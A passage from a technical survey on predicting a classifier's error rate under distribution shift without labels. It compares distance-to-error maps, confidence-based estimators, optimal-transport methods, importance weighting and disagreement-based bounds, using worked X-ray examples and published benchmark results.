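A distance-to-error map replaces these unknown quantities with evidence from labelled shifted batches. That evidence applies only if future shifts resemble the fitted ones closely enough that batches at the same distance have about the same error rate. If every batch at distance d has an expected error rate within 3 percentage points of the map's value g(d), the map's predictions are off by at most 3 points, apart from sampling noise. The bounds do not guarantee this consistency, because they allow a wide range of error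 rates at each distance, while the map gives only one.

The condition holds most clearly when shifts differ only in severity, as with fog of varying thickness. As the fog thickens, the batches follow a single path away from the calibration sample. If the distance always increases along this path, each distance corresponds to one thickness and therefore to one error rate. If the error rate also increases along the path, it rises with distance, and a monotone fit is appropriate.

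In the first example, moving images from A to C is such a path. When a share t of all images has moved, the total variation distance is t and the error rate is (4.8 + 28t)%. Two labelled batches, at distances of 0.1 and 0.3 with error rates of 7.6% and 13.2%, would be enough to find this line. The line would correctly predict an error rate of 10.4% for the second hospital, but it would also predict 10.4% for the third, which is more than twice the true rate there.

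More generally, if a fraction w of the moved images ends up in C and the rest in B, the error rate is 4.8% + 28wt points. Each value of w gives a different line, flat at w = 0 and steepest at w = 1. Moving images out of C gives lines that slope downwards. Together, the lines form a fan whose edges are the total variation bound. Fitting a map selects one of these lines, which is accurate only for shifts with a similar w.

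A map fitted to batches along a single path can predict the error rate even if the path is not a covariate shift, as long as the labels change along with the inputs in the same way as in the fitted batches. In the example with cloudy images, suppose pneumonia falls steadily from 50% of patients to 10%. The total variation distance between the calibration and deployment images rises from 0 to 0.24, and the error rate rises from 20% to 28%. A map fitted along this path would correctly predict the 28% error rate, although η has changed. The same prediction would be 11 points too high for a covariate shift with the same images.

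SCUE's mixtures of correctly classified and misclassified images also form a single path, and the light mist in the earlier example leaves it.

Along some paths, distance stops predicting error beyond a certain severity. Once a domain classifier can separate foggy images from clear ones perfectly, the distance stays at 2 even as thicker fog causes more errors. If images can be both foggy and dark, many combinations of fog and darkness have the same distance, so one map from distance to error fits them all only if they cause about the same number of errors.

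Garg and colleagues object to distance-based maps because the relation between distance and accuracy can vary greatly with the type of shift, and because making labelled batches with the right relation requires knowledge of future shifts that developers often lack before deployment. A developer can at least plot error against distance separately for fog, darkness, blur and any other likely changes. If the curves nearly coincide, one map can serve for all of them. If the error rate at a distance of 0.2 is 5% for one change and 10% for another, the predicted range for a batch at that distance must cover at least 5% to 10%, unless the developer knows which change has occurred.

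## Accuracy of the predictions on unfamiliar kinds of shift

Before deployment, a developer can map distance to error for fog, blur and darkness. A new hospital may bring a different kind of change, and the map is useful there only if error still relates to distance in the same way. Earlier results were not encouraging, since Deng and Zheng's line missed by up to 14 points on real images and a larger share of SCUE's alarms were false on new corruptions. Guillory and colleagues tested this most directly. They fitted maps on artificially damaged photographs, then predicted accuracy on other kinds of damage, on images from new sources, and on photographs that other researchers had picked because a classifier gets them wrong.

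### Twelve classifiers and three kinds of test

All the classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They ranged from AlexNet, an early network, to much deeper ones, and included three trained with distorted images to make them more robust. The damaged photographs came from ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images at five strengths. Guillory and colleagues kept similar corruptions together, fitting the maps on 11 kinds (noise, weather effects such as fog, and digital effects such as JPEG compression) and testing them on the other eight, mostly blurs.

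Three of the six natural test sets were versions of ImageNet-V2, which was collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. The other three contained video frames (ImageNet-Vid-Robust), sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) and artistic depictions (ImageNet-Rendition). The hardest test was ImageNet-A, the collection of unaltered photographs chosen because a classifier had mislabeled them.

For each classifier, the team fitted a separate straight line to predict the drop in accuracy from distance. They measured distance from ordinary ImageNet validation images using penultimate-layer features. Separate lines were necessary because the Fréchet distance and the linear version of MMD hardly correlated with the accuracy drop when all networks were pooled, but correlated much better within a single network. Replacing the lines with small neural networks gave similar results.

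### Average confidence and difference of confidences

The study compared the distances with two simpler quantities. Average confidence is the mean of the classifier's confidence over a batch:

AC(batch) = (1/n) Σ confidence(x)

If confidence is calibrated on the new inputs, average confidence equals expected accuracy, so one minus average confidence is an estimate of the error rate. This estimate requires no labels or fitting, but it is too low when the classifier is overconfident, as neural networks often are.

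The difference of confidences (DoC) measures how far average confidence has fallen since calibration:

DoC = AC(calibration sample) − AC(deployment batch)

A developer can add DoC directly to the old error rate, or treat it like a distance and fit a line that predicts the rise in error from it. Suppose a classifier has an average confidence of 92% and an error rate of 12% on old X-rays, so it is overconfident by 4 points. On new X-rays its average confidence is 80%. Average confidence alone predicts an error rate of 20%. DoC is the 12-point drop in confidence, and adding it to the old error rate gives 24%, the same as adding the 4 points of overconfidence to the 20%. If errors on labelled shifted batches rise by 1.3 points for each point of lost confidence, the prediction becomes 27.6%.

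Unlike a distance, DoC can be negative. If the new X-rays are easier and the classifier is more confident, DoC predicts fewer errors, whereas a method that assumes error rises with distance would predict more.

### Results on ImageNet

The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points, averaged over the classifiers. The "rotation" method trains a simple model to recognize how far an image has been rotated, and uses its accuracy on the new images as the measure of shift.

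| Method | Held-out corruptions | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |
| Average confidence | 7.5 | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| Domain-classifier distance | 5.2 | 33.5 | 110.9 |
| AUC of the domain classifier | 4.2 | 20.7 | 94.0 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
| MMD (linear) | 4.9 | 10.4 | 73.8 |
| Rotation | 9.4 | 11.5 | 66.5 |
| DoC, used directly | 4.3 | 7.2 | 47.4 |
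| DoC, with a fitted line | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.9 |

(For average confidence on natural shifts, Guillory and colleagues give 9.2 in their text and 8.7 in their own table.)

On held-out corruptions, the Fréchet distance predicted the error rate as well as DoC did, and nearly every distance beat average confidence. On natural shifts, the Fréchet distance's prediction error tripled, and every distance did worse than average confidence, which needs no labelled shifted batches. Someone who tested only on held-out corruptions would have missed this drop in accuracy.

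The distances had some value, since MMD cut the error of assuming no change by more than half. It is uncertain whether MMD is worse than average confidence, because their average errors, 10 ± 1.8 and 9.2 ± 1.9 points, have overlapping intervals. The advantage of DoC, at 5.0 ± 1.0, is much clearer. But all these averages come from only six test sets, three of which are versions of one collection, and testing twelve classifiers on the same images does not make up for having so few distinct test sets.

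The prediction error also depended on which corruptions the team used to fit the lines. When they used the blur group instead, the error on natural shifts fell from 20.7 to 13.3 points for the domain classifier's AUC but rose from 5.0 to 6.6 points for DoC. DoC still had a lower error than all the distances.

DoC's prediction error was roughly half that of average confidence on each natural test set, but its predictions for sketches and artistic depictions were still worse than those of average confidence for ordinary photographs. The confidence-based methods also nearly always predicted too few errors on natural shifts. For a hospital deciding whether to keep using a classifier, underestimating errors is more dangerous than overestimating them.

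All the methods failed on ImageNet-A. The classifiers' accuracy fell by about 87 points, and DoC's predictions were off by 39. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so these errors must have been almost entirely underestimates of the drop, which DoC predicted to be only about 48 points. The Fréchet distance predicted a drop of about 15 points. The two domain-classifier measures had larger errors than an assumption of no change would have given, which almost certainly means that their lines predicted an improvement. An average error above 100 points is possible only because the predictions were not restricted to between 0% and 100%.

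Error rates on ImageNet-A are hard to predict from distances because its makers selected images by the classifier's errors rather than by appearance. These inputs have high conditional error η(x) but need not lie far from ordinary ones. Predictions can also be far off on other datasets where the classifier does badly. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* reports that the predictions of later label-free methods also become less accurate as the true error rate rises.

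DoC brought much smaller gains for classifiers whose training included distorted images, and none for the one trained with two such methods, AugMix and DeepAugment. Guillory and colleagues suspect that the measured shifts are misleading for these classifiers because the distortions were in their training images but not in the reference images. Training on distortions also seems to have made corruptions a poorer guide to the effect of natural shifts, because it reduced the harm from corruptions more. Corruptions lowered a standard 50-layer network's accuracy by 37 points and natural shifts lowered it by 25, while the network trained with both methods lost 20 points on each. A developer who trains an X-ray classifier on blurred and darkened images should therefore fit the map on images changed in other ways.

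### Why natural images are harder to predict

The held-out corruptions applied new kinds of damage to the same ImageNet validation images used in every other corrupted test set. The objects, their difficulty and the labelling therefore stayed fixed, and only the damage varied. A natural test set can change all of these at once, as Caltech's clear, simple photographs did in Deng and Zheng's test.

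Sample size may also have contributed. The team computed the Fréchet distance on whole datasets, and each version of ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images while a full corrupted set has 50,000. Small samples inflate this distance, so ImageNet-V2 could appear further away than an equally shifted corrupted set.

Guillory and colleagues suggest two explanations for the contrast between corruptions and natural shifts. The distances may mainly capture artificial changes, or the relationship between distance and error fitted on artificial changes may be wrong for natural ones. Their other results give some support to both explanations.

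Across the natural test sets, the domain-classifier measures correlated with the accuracy drop better than the Fréchet distance or MMD did, yet their predictions were the worst. This suggests that they carried information about natural shifts, but that the lines fitted on corruptions gave the wrong conversion from distance to error, possibly because such distances have a maximum. If a domain classifier can easily recognize noise and pixelation, most of the corrupted batches lie close to that maximum, where a tiny difference in distance corresponds to a large difference in error. The fitted line is then very steep, and a natural batch at a slightly smaller distance gets an absurd prediction.

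The team also reversed the test, fitting on the natural sets and predicting accuracy on corruptions. The Fréchet distance missed by 4.5 points on the blur group and 5.6 on the other group, compared with 9.6 and 7.0 for DoC, so confidence is not always the better predictor. A Fréchet map fitted on natural images can work for corruptions, even though the reverse failed. This could happen if the natural sets scatter widely around any line, or if some of them lie at greater distances than the corruptions, so that only a line fitted on corruptions has to extrapolate.

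On ImageNet-A, using better data for the fit hardly helped the distances. Fitting on natural shifts lowered the prediction error from 71.3 to 69.1 points for the Fréchet distance and from 73.8 to 72.4 for MMD. The error for DoC fell more, from 38.9 to 29.3. The Fréchet distance and MMD themselves seem to lack the information needed to predict the error rate on this dataset.

### Maps fitted on real images

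Sun, Leng and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test, in which they fitted the distance-based predictions on data similar to the test images. For *CIFAR-10-Warehouse*, they collected 180 test sets for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and ships. They made 95 sets by searching for each class in a particular colour, for example "a yellow dog", and 48 by searching for cartoons. They made the other 37 with an image generator, some showing odd combinations such as an animal painted on a T-shirt. To predict accuracy on each set, they fitted a line relating distance to accuracy on the other 179. For comparison, they did the same with 188 sets of corrupted images.

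The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points, averaged over 40 classifiers.

| | Corruptions | Colour searches | Cartoon searches | Generated | All 180 new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 6.04 | 6.24 | 9.48 | 7.43 | 7.35 |
| DoC | 3.81 | 4.63 | 10.10 | 7.86 | 6.75 |

In the ImageNet study, predictions from the Fréchet distance had more than twice the error of predictions from DoC on natural shifts. Here the two have similar errors, and the Fréchet distance is slightly more accurate on cartoons and generated images. The experiments use different images and classifiers, but we would expect this result if much of DoC's advantage on ImageNet came from a map that transfers better from corruptions to natural shifts.

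Even with suitable fitting data, the Fréchet predictions were inaccurate. They were off by an average of 7 points, which is large for a classifier whose error rate might be 10% or 20%. The fit also required 179 labelled sets of varied images, which few developers have. Those sets included images from the same search engine in other colours, so the left-out set was not truly unfamiliar. Accuracy still varied widely with the source of the images. For one network, RepVGG-A0, the predictions were off by 4.0 points on photographs from Flickr and 9.9 on those from Bing.

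One advantage of the Fréchet distance is that the accuracy of its predictions varied from classifier to classifier about as much on the new sets as on corruptions, whereas the accuracy of confidence-based predictions varied much more on the new sets. A developer with an unusual network might value the distance's consistency.

Even for corruptions, some predictions can be far off when the average error is low. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, plotted distance against accuracy for a 50-layer network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Two batches had Fréchet distances of 223.36 and 224.04 but error rates of 38.9% and 53.0%. A method that predicts nearly the same error rate for both must be wrong by about 7 points on at least one. With MMD, two batches at almost equal distances had error rates of 33.5% and 52.3%,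 so the same reasoning gives an error of about 9 points. Xie and colleagues picked these pairs to show the problem, so the pairs don't indicate how large the errors usually are.

### Text

Few researchers have tested distance-to-error maps outside image classification. Studies of text usually report how strongly distance correlates with lost performance, without fitting a map and checking its predictions on new shifts.

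*Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 distance measures on 130 shifts from one kind of text to another, for sentiment analysis, part-of-speech tagging and named-entity recognition. Measures such as MMD and the domain-classifier distance were good indicators of the performance drop when computed on features from modern language models. Older measures based on word frequencies were also reliable.

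Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, measured changes in performance across seven tasks and more than 14,000 shifts. Large language models given only a few examples in their prompt were less affected by a change in the kind of text than models trained for the task were. Those examples influence such a model little compared with everything else it has learned, so their distance from the new text may matter little.

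Their analysis also suggests why distance can predict performance changes poorly even for ordinary trained models. Part of a performance drop comes from the new text being harder for any model. In one of their illustrations, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on domain C, while a model trained on C scores 70 on C and 85 on A. The score therefore falls 15 points when moving from A to C and rises 15 when moving from C to A. If the distance between the two domains is the same in both directions, a single map from distance to score change predicts the same change for both moves and must be wrong by at least 15 points for one of them. Calderon and colleagues found that many large drops were due to harder text.

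### Tables of data and medical images

For tabular data, such as loan or insurance records, the distance that correlates most strongly with the drop in accuracy needs labels. *TabMF* (Kamel, Atienza and colleagues, 2026) turns a labelled dataset into a list of numbers and measures the distance between the lists for the old and new data. Across nine prediction tasks, this distance had a rank correlation of 0.933 with the published drop in accuracy, compared with 0.733 for a version based on conventional summary statistics. Both distances put the tasks in roughly the right order of severity, but the ranking does not give a predicted error rate for any of them. Anyone with the labels needed to compute the distance could also measure the error rate directly.

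Data collected over time show that the direction of the relation between shift and error can vary. *TabReD* (2024) tracks both in several industrial datasets, using disagreement among several networks as a proxy for shift. Error rose with shift for an insurance dataset and for housing prices, but performance on loan defaults seemed to improve as shift grew. *TabReD* suggests that outcomes can become less noisy, and therefore easier to predict, even while the shift harms the model. A map from shift to error fitted on the insurance data would have wrongly predicted that errors on loan defaults would rise with shift.

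Recent work has mostly moved away from testing distances as predictors of the error rate. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested monitors for tabular models on 14 datasets, but these monitors only raise alarms and do not predict an error rate. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, repeated the move from synthetic to natural images with 12 measures, all of which use the classifier's outputs and not its input features. The predictions of one measure, DoC, strayed from the fitted line for one network on ImageNet-Sketch and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs.

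DoC's large advantage over average confidence does not always recur. In *ALSA* (2025), the mean absolute errors on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the CIFAR-10 classes, were 4.69 points for DoC and 4.82 for average confidence. On the similar CIFAR-10.2, they were 7.84 for DoC and 7.97 for average confidence. When used directly, DoC can correct only the overconfidence already visible on the old data, so it adds little for a classifier that had almost none there.

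In medical imaging, Li and colleagues concentrate on confidence-based estimates and object that distance methods need the old data for every new estimate, a separately fitted regression, or both. The first objection does not apply to the Fréchet distance, which needs only the stored means and covariances of the old data. The second is harder to answer, because fitting the regression requires labelled shifted batches that resemble future shifts. There seems to be no published test that fits a distance-to-error map on altered X-rays and compares its predictions with the actual error rates at several new hospitals, although Guillory and colleagues introduced the problem with the example of a new hospital.

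## Estimates that use the classifier's own outputs

In the earlier example with three groups of X-rays, the error rate rose at the second hospital but not at the third, and a map from distance to error could not be used to distinguish the two. The classifier's confidence might distinguish them. Suppose its confidence is 98% for patients who stand or sit and 70% for patients who lie in bed, which matches its accuracy in each group. One minus the average confidence then equals the true error rate at each hospital, which is 4.8% at the first, 10.4% at the second and 4.8% at the third.

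A classifier's outputs can help predict its error rate because they show which inputs it classifies with low confidence. If a new scanner makes every image look different but no harder to classify, the distance between calibration and deployment inputs rises, while the classifier's confidence may stay the same.

The same example also shows how estimates based on outputs can fail. If the classifier is 98% confident about patients in bed too, average confidence predicts an error rate of 2% at all three hospitals. The difference of confidences, which adds the fall in average confidence to the old error rate, predicts 4.8% at all three. No other formula based on the class scores could do better, because the scores would have the same distribution at every hospital.

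Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, explain when to expect such confident mistakes. A network's confidence usually drops on images that are ambiguous because they lie where two classes overlap, but it can be very high, for no good reason, on images unlike anything in the training data.

### Average thresholded confidence

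Deng and Zheng's rule, which counted predictions above a confidence threshold as correct, left open how to choose the threshold. Garg and colleagues take it from the calibration sample:

1. Give each calibration input a score that tends to be higher when the classifier is right, such as its confidence.
2. Choose the threshold t so that the share of calibration inputs with a score below t equals the classifier's error rate on them.
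3. Report the share of deployment inputs with a score below t as the predicted error rate.

Suppose the confidences on ten calibration images are 0.55, 0.62, 0.71, 0.80, 0.86, 0.90, 0.93, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99, and the classifier is wrong on the second and the sixth, so its error rate is 20%. A threshold of 0.65 is suitable because 20% of the confidences are below it. On ten deployment images the confidences are 0.51, 0.58, 0.60, 0.64, 0.77, 0.83, 0.88, 0.91, 0.95 and 0.97. Four of these are below 0.65, so the predicted error rate is 40%. Average confidence falls only from 83.0% to 76.4%, so the difference of confidences would add 6.6 points to the calibration error rate and predict 26.6%.

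Two calibration images fall below the threshold and the classifier got two wrong, but they are not the same two. The method assumes that these counts will still match after the shift. Garg and colleagues point out that the threshold at which the counts match could be different for the deployment inputs.

The threshold can also be uncertain. In the example, a threshold of 0.63 fits the calibration images as well as 0.65 does, but it gives a predicted error rate of 30%. Larger samples reduce this uncertainty but do not remove it. If a classifier has an error rate of 1%, only five of 500 calibration images lie below the threshold.

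One advantage of the method is that it uses only the order of the scores. If a classifier is overconfident in the same way before and after the shift, for example by giving a score of 0.9 whenever the true probability is 0.7, the threshold moves with the scores and the estimate stays the same. The method fails when the shift makes the classifier more confident in its mistakes.

Garg and colleagues also tried negative entropy as the score, Σ p log p over the class probabilities p, which is higher when the probability is concentrated on few classes. With two classes, both scores rank the inputs identically, so they give the same estimate. Across image and text datasets, average thresholded confidence was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods, and it needed no labelled shifted batches.

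### Pseudo-label shift

The mix of a classifier's answers can reveal mistakes even when it is confident in every answer. If half the patients have pneumonia and the classifier answers "pneumonia" for all of them, at least half of its answers are wrong. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, call the gap between the predicted and true class shares pseudo-label shift, because the predictions are used in place of labels. To calculate it, they take the absolute difference between the predicted and true shares for each class, add these differences, and halve the total.

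The error rate is never below the pseudo-label shift, but can be far above it. For example, if cats and dogs are equally common, a classifier that mistakes every cat for a dog and every dog for a cat has a pseudo-label shift of 0 and an error rate of 100%.

Lu and colleagues found that, on corrupted CIFAR images, average confidence estimated the error rate less accurately as pseudo-label shift grew. This shift is the difference between the predicted and true class frequencies. Measuring it requires labels, so they assume that each class is as common in deployment as in the calibration sample.

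### Confidence optimal transport

Confidence optimal transport, a method from Lu and colleagues, matches each deployment input to a label from a set with the same class proportions as the calibration sample. The mismatch between an input and a label is one minus the classifier's probability for that class. The method chooses the matching with the lowest average mismatch, and that average is the predicted error rate. It is also the Wasserstein distance between the class scores and the assumed labels, so no fitted map is needed to convert this distance into an error rate.

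Suppose the classifier gives four X-rays pneumonia probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. It answers "pneumonia" for all four, and average confidence predicts an error rate of 20%. If half the calibration patients had pneumonia, two of the four X-rays must be matched to "no pneumonia". Each match adds the probability that the classifier gave to the other label, and the total is smallest when the last two X-rays are the ones matched to "no pneumonia". They add 0.8 and 0.6, and the first two add 0.1 each, so the predicted error rate is the average, 40%. If half of these four patients really have pneumonia, the true error rate is 50%.

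Average confidence is the same calculation with each input matched to its own predicted class. That class is always the closest label to the input's scores, so confidence optimal transport never predicts a lower error rate than average confidence does. If the assumed class shares are right, the transport estimate is also at least half the pseudo-label shift, which is the distance from the predicted classes to the true ones. By the triangle inequality, this shift is at most the distance from the predicted classes to the scores plus the distance from the scores to the true classes. The first distance is the average-confidence estimate, and the second is the transport estimate, which is at least as large.

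A thresholded version uses the share of deployment inputs whose cost is at or above a threshold as the predicted error rate, instead of the average cost. The threshold is set so that the same share among the calibration inputs equals their known error rate. With a threshold of 0.5, this version would correctly predict a 50% error rate for the four X-rays.

Because the method assumes that class shares stay the same, it is unsuitable for some of the moves between hospitals described earlier. If a perfect and fully confident classifier were moved from Mount Sinai (34.2% pneumonia) to the NIH (1.2%), its error rate would be 0%, but confidence optimal transport would predict 33%.

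Lu and colleagues compared the methods on images and text after calibrating each classifier's confidence on old data. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points for some of their tests. "Thresholded confidence" is Garg and colleagues' method with negative entropy.

| Test data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence | Optimal transport | Thresholded transport |
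|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted ImageNet photographs | 10.3 | 9.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| New ImageNet test sets | 8.5 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Objects of unfamiliar subtypes (Nonliving-26) | 31.4 | 30.5 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 9.4 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Online comments | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

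Thresholded transport was best on the first four rows and worst on the last, which Lu and colleagues attribute to a change in the class shares. In Nonliving-26, the classifier is trained on some subtypes of each class and tested on others, as if it had learned "dog" from golden retrievers and was then tested on huskies. For some shifts in that collection, thresholded confidence predicted an error rate of about 10% when nearly every answer was wrong.

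(The published results for two other collections with unfamiliar subtypes, Entity-13 and Living-17, are identical for seven of the eight methods. One of the two rows is probably a copying mistake.)

### Radar at sea

A radar study shows how large the advantage can be when pseudo-label shift is the main problem. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 71 recordings from a coastal radar in China. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording, to distinguish targets such as buoys and a cargo ship from wave echoes, which change with the weather. They then tested each detector on the other 70 recordings.

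They proposed two estimators under new names, but the formulas are those of Lu and colleagues' confidence optimal transport and its thresholded version. They did not compare their estimators with these methods. The study is therefore best read as a test of Lu and colleagues' methods on a new kind of data.

With two classes, the balanced mean absolute error was 32.2 points for average confidence, 27.1 for thresholded confidence, 3.8 for optimal transport and 2.2 for thresholded transport. With five classes, the transport methods' errors rose to 9.5 and 6.2 points, while the confidence methods' errors were all above 31. To calculate the balanced error, Zang and colleagues grouped the tests by true error rate, averaged within each group, and weighted the groups equally. Rare, severe failures therefore count as much as common, mild ones, and the typical error of thresholded confidence may have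 been much smaller than 27 points.

The transport estimates again assume that class shares stay the same. That is reasonable for recordings made at one site over three days, but a radar in regular use may detect many ships in one hour and none in the next.

### Importance weighting

Confidence optimal transport keeps the class shares fixed. Importance weighting, introduced earlier for covariate shift, weights the known error on each calibration input x by Q(x)/P(x), so it uses a ratio for each input rather than a single distance.

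The classifier that produces the domain-classifier distance can also produce the weights. Suppose it has learned from n calibration inputs and m deployment inputs, and h(x) is its estimated probability that input x belongs to the deployment batch. The weight is

w(x) = (n / m) · h(x) / (1 − h(x))

With 1,000 calibration images and 500 deployment images, a calibration image with h(x) = 0.6 gets the weight 2 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 3, meaning that images like it are three times as common in deployment as in calibration.

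The two groups must overlap, since a calibration sample without patients in bed cannot be used to estimate how often the classifier is wrong about them. Weak overlap makes the weighted error rate noisy. Suppose 10 of 1,000 calibration images share half of the total weight equally, and the other 990 share the rest equally. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², the weighted error rate is then about as noisy as an unweighted one from 40 images. A network that recognizes the hospital almost perfectly, like the one in the pneumonia study, would put nearly all the weight on a few images.

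A cruder version divides the range of the classifier's confidence into intervals and weights each calibration input by how much more or less common its interval is at deployment. This avoids comparing whole images, but it assumes that the error rate at each level of confidence stays the same. In Lu and colleagues' tests, it did about as well as average confidence. In the radar study, its balanced error with two classes was 32.0 points.

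**Recalibrating with weights.** *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) uses the weights to correct the classifier's confidence. The method computes w(x) as above, then fits a function from the classifier's score to the probability of the positive class, weighting each calibration input by w(x). It then applies this function to the scores of the deployment inputs. If the function returns 0.7 for a patient whom the classifier called positive, that patient adds 0.3 to the expected number of errors.

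For example, suppose that among patients whose X-rays get a pneumonia score of 0.8 from the classifier, 90% of those X-rayed on fixed machines and 60% of those X-rayed on portable machines have pneumonia. If the two machines are equally common among these X-rays in the calibration sample, 75% of the patients with this score have pneumonia. If 80% of the X-rays with this score at a new hospital are portable, the weights are 1.6 for portable and 0.4 for fixed, and the corrected probability is 66%. The expected error rate for a "pneumonia" answer rises from 25% to 34%, even though the score is still 0.8.

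Białek and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling noise, the predicted error rate differs from the true error rate by at most the average gap between the corrected and true probabilities on the deployment inputs. Measuring that gap would require deployment labels. The method can also estimate measures such as precision, which suits tasks with a rare class better than the error rate does.

The new method was tested on US census data, with five prediction tasks, 50 states and five types of model. The models were trained on 2015 data and the estimators were fitted on 2016 data, then used to predict the models' performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. Across 959 combinations of dataset and model, the new method was more accurate than the other methods tested. The shifts were fairly mild, since a state's population changes little in two years and the earlier and later data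 overlap almost completely.

*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) compares plain average confidence with more complex estimators on synthetic data under covariate shift. Average confidence was often the best, but the ranking of the estimators varied heavily from case to case.

**Matching a few averages.** The task may also not require estimating Q(x)/P(x) everywhere. At the second hospital, patients in bed rise from 10% to 30% of the images. Giving them a weight of 3 and everyone else a weight of 7/9 yields the correct error rate of 10.4%. These weights ignore the change in the balance between standing and sitting patients, but that doesn't affect the result because the classifier errs equally often on both groups.

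*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea for tabular data. It weights the calibration sample so that the averages of chosen features match those of the deployment batch. Of all the weights that achieve this, it uses the most even ones, which reduces noise. The matched averages are the shares of inputs that fall in each of ten intervals of every column and of the model's prediction. Across several kinds of shift, the resulting estimates were 30% to 70% more accurate than those of earlier methods.

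The choice of features matters. In one of their examples, one group has half its values at −1 and half at 1, and the other has half at −2 and half at 2. Both have the same average, so matching the average alone would miss the change entirely. If the two groups overlap too little for any set of weights to reproduce the deployment averages, the method uses the weights that come closest.

### Distance as a check on confidence

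Roschewitz and Glocker return to distance, but measure it for each input instead of the whole batch. They take the average distance from an input to its 25 nearest training inputs in the penultimate layer, and set a limit at the 99th percentile of this distance on held-out data from the original source. They count every deployment input beyond the limit as an error, however confident the classifier is, and apply thresholded confidence to the rest.

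Suppose 100 of 1,000 deployment images have low confidence, 250 are beyond the distance limit, and 50 of these are both. Thresholded confidence alone predicts an error rate of 10%, while the combined method counts the 300 images that meet either condition and predicts 30%. Even when nothing has changed, about 1% of inputs are beyond the limit, so the distance check can raise the estimate by up to one percentage point. The best version of the method sets a separate limit for each class.

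They tested it on 13 image classification tasks, with 18 to 259 models each, and report a 27% improvement over confidence optimal transport. This figure is the median relative reduction in mean absolute error across the tasks, so it does not describe a typical prediction. Recalculating from the 15 rows of their results table gives the same median, but the mean reduction is only about 10%. The method did better on ten rows and worse on five. Some of these rows appear below, in percentage points.

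| Test data | Thresholded confidence | With the distance check | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 26.8 | 18.0 | 31.7 |
| Tissue images from another site (PathMNIST) | 2.7 | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| Tissue slides with other stains (Camelyon17) | 6.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| House numbers, after training on MNIST | 49.5 | 16.0 | 15.2 |
| Paintings, sketches and cartoons (PACS) | 46.0 | 26.2 | 12.6 |

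The comparison with thresholded confidence alone is the better test of what distance adds. Adding the distance check improved the estimate on every row except one, a set of wildlife photographs with some classes missing from the held-out data. The gains were largest where the classifier was confidently wrong about unfamiliar images.

The check is too pessimistic when a classifier stays accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Roschewitz and Glocker acknowledge that it may reject too many images under very large shifts such as those in PACS. They accept this risk because an unnecessary audit does less harm than a false assurance. A hospital with a new scanner would probably agree at first, but it would need labels to find out whether the classifier was making more mistakes.

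### Searching for a classifier that disagrees

The methods so far produce estimates, which can be too low. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg instead look for an upper limit on the error rate. They ask how high the error rate of the deployed classifier h could be if the true labels followed another simple rule that fits the old data about as well.

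For any second classifier f, the disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, f) = Q(h ≠ f) − P(h ≠ f)

the share of deployment inputs on which the two disagree, minus the same share for calibration inputs. If f were the true labelling, disagreement with it would be error, and Δ would be exactly the rise in the error rate. The true labelling of the new inputs is unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a "critic" that agrees with h on old inputs as much as possible and disagrees on new ones as much as possible. The critic is a linear function of the network's late features or of its raw class scores.

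Their condition is that the true labelling has a disagreement discrepancy no larger than the critic's. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

err_Q(h) ≤ measured err_P(h) + measured Δ(h, critic) + √((n + 4m) log(1/δ) / (2nm))

where n and m are the numbers of calibration and deployment inputs. Suppose the old error rate is 5%, and the critic disagrees with h on 2% of old inputs and 14% of new ones. The first two terms add up to 17%. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.01, the last term adds 3.4 points, so the limit is 20.4%. With only 500 deployment inputs, the last term is 7.4 points.

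This bound is tighter than the classical discrepancy bound because only the deployed classifier matters, and the condition replaces the unknown joint error λ. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the condition is plausible because they chose the critic to disagree with h as much as possible, while nobody chose the true labels to make h fail.

However, the condition is hard to check in advance because, apart from sampling noise, it is equivalent to the bound. It fails at the fourth hospital in the earlier example, where the images are the same but the definition of pneumonia has changed. Every critic disagrees with h equally often on old and new images, so Δ is 0 while the error rate rises from 4.8% to 33.6%.

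The evidence for the condition therefore comes from tests on 11 image datasets. The table shows how often the predicted error rate was at least as high as the true one, and the mean absolute error of the predictions in percentage points.

| Method | True error not underestimated | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | 30.0% | 6.7 |
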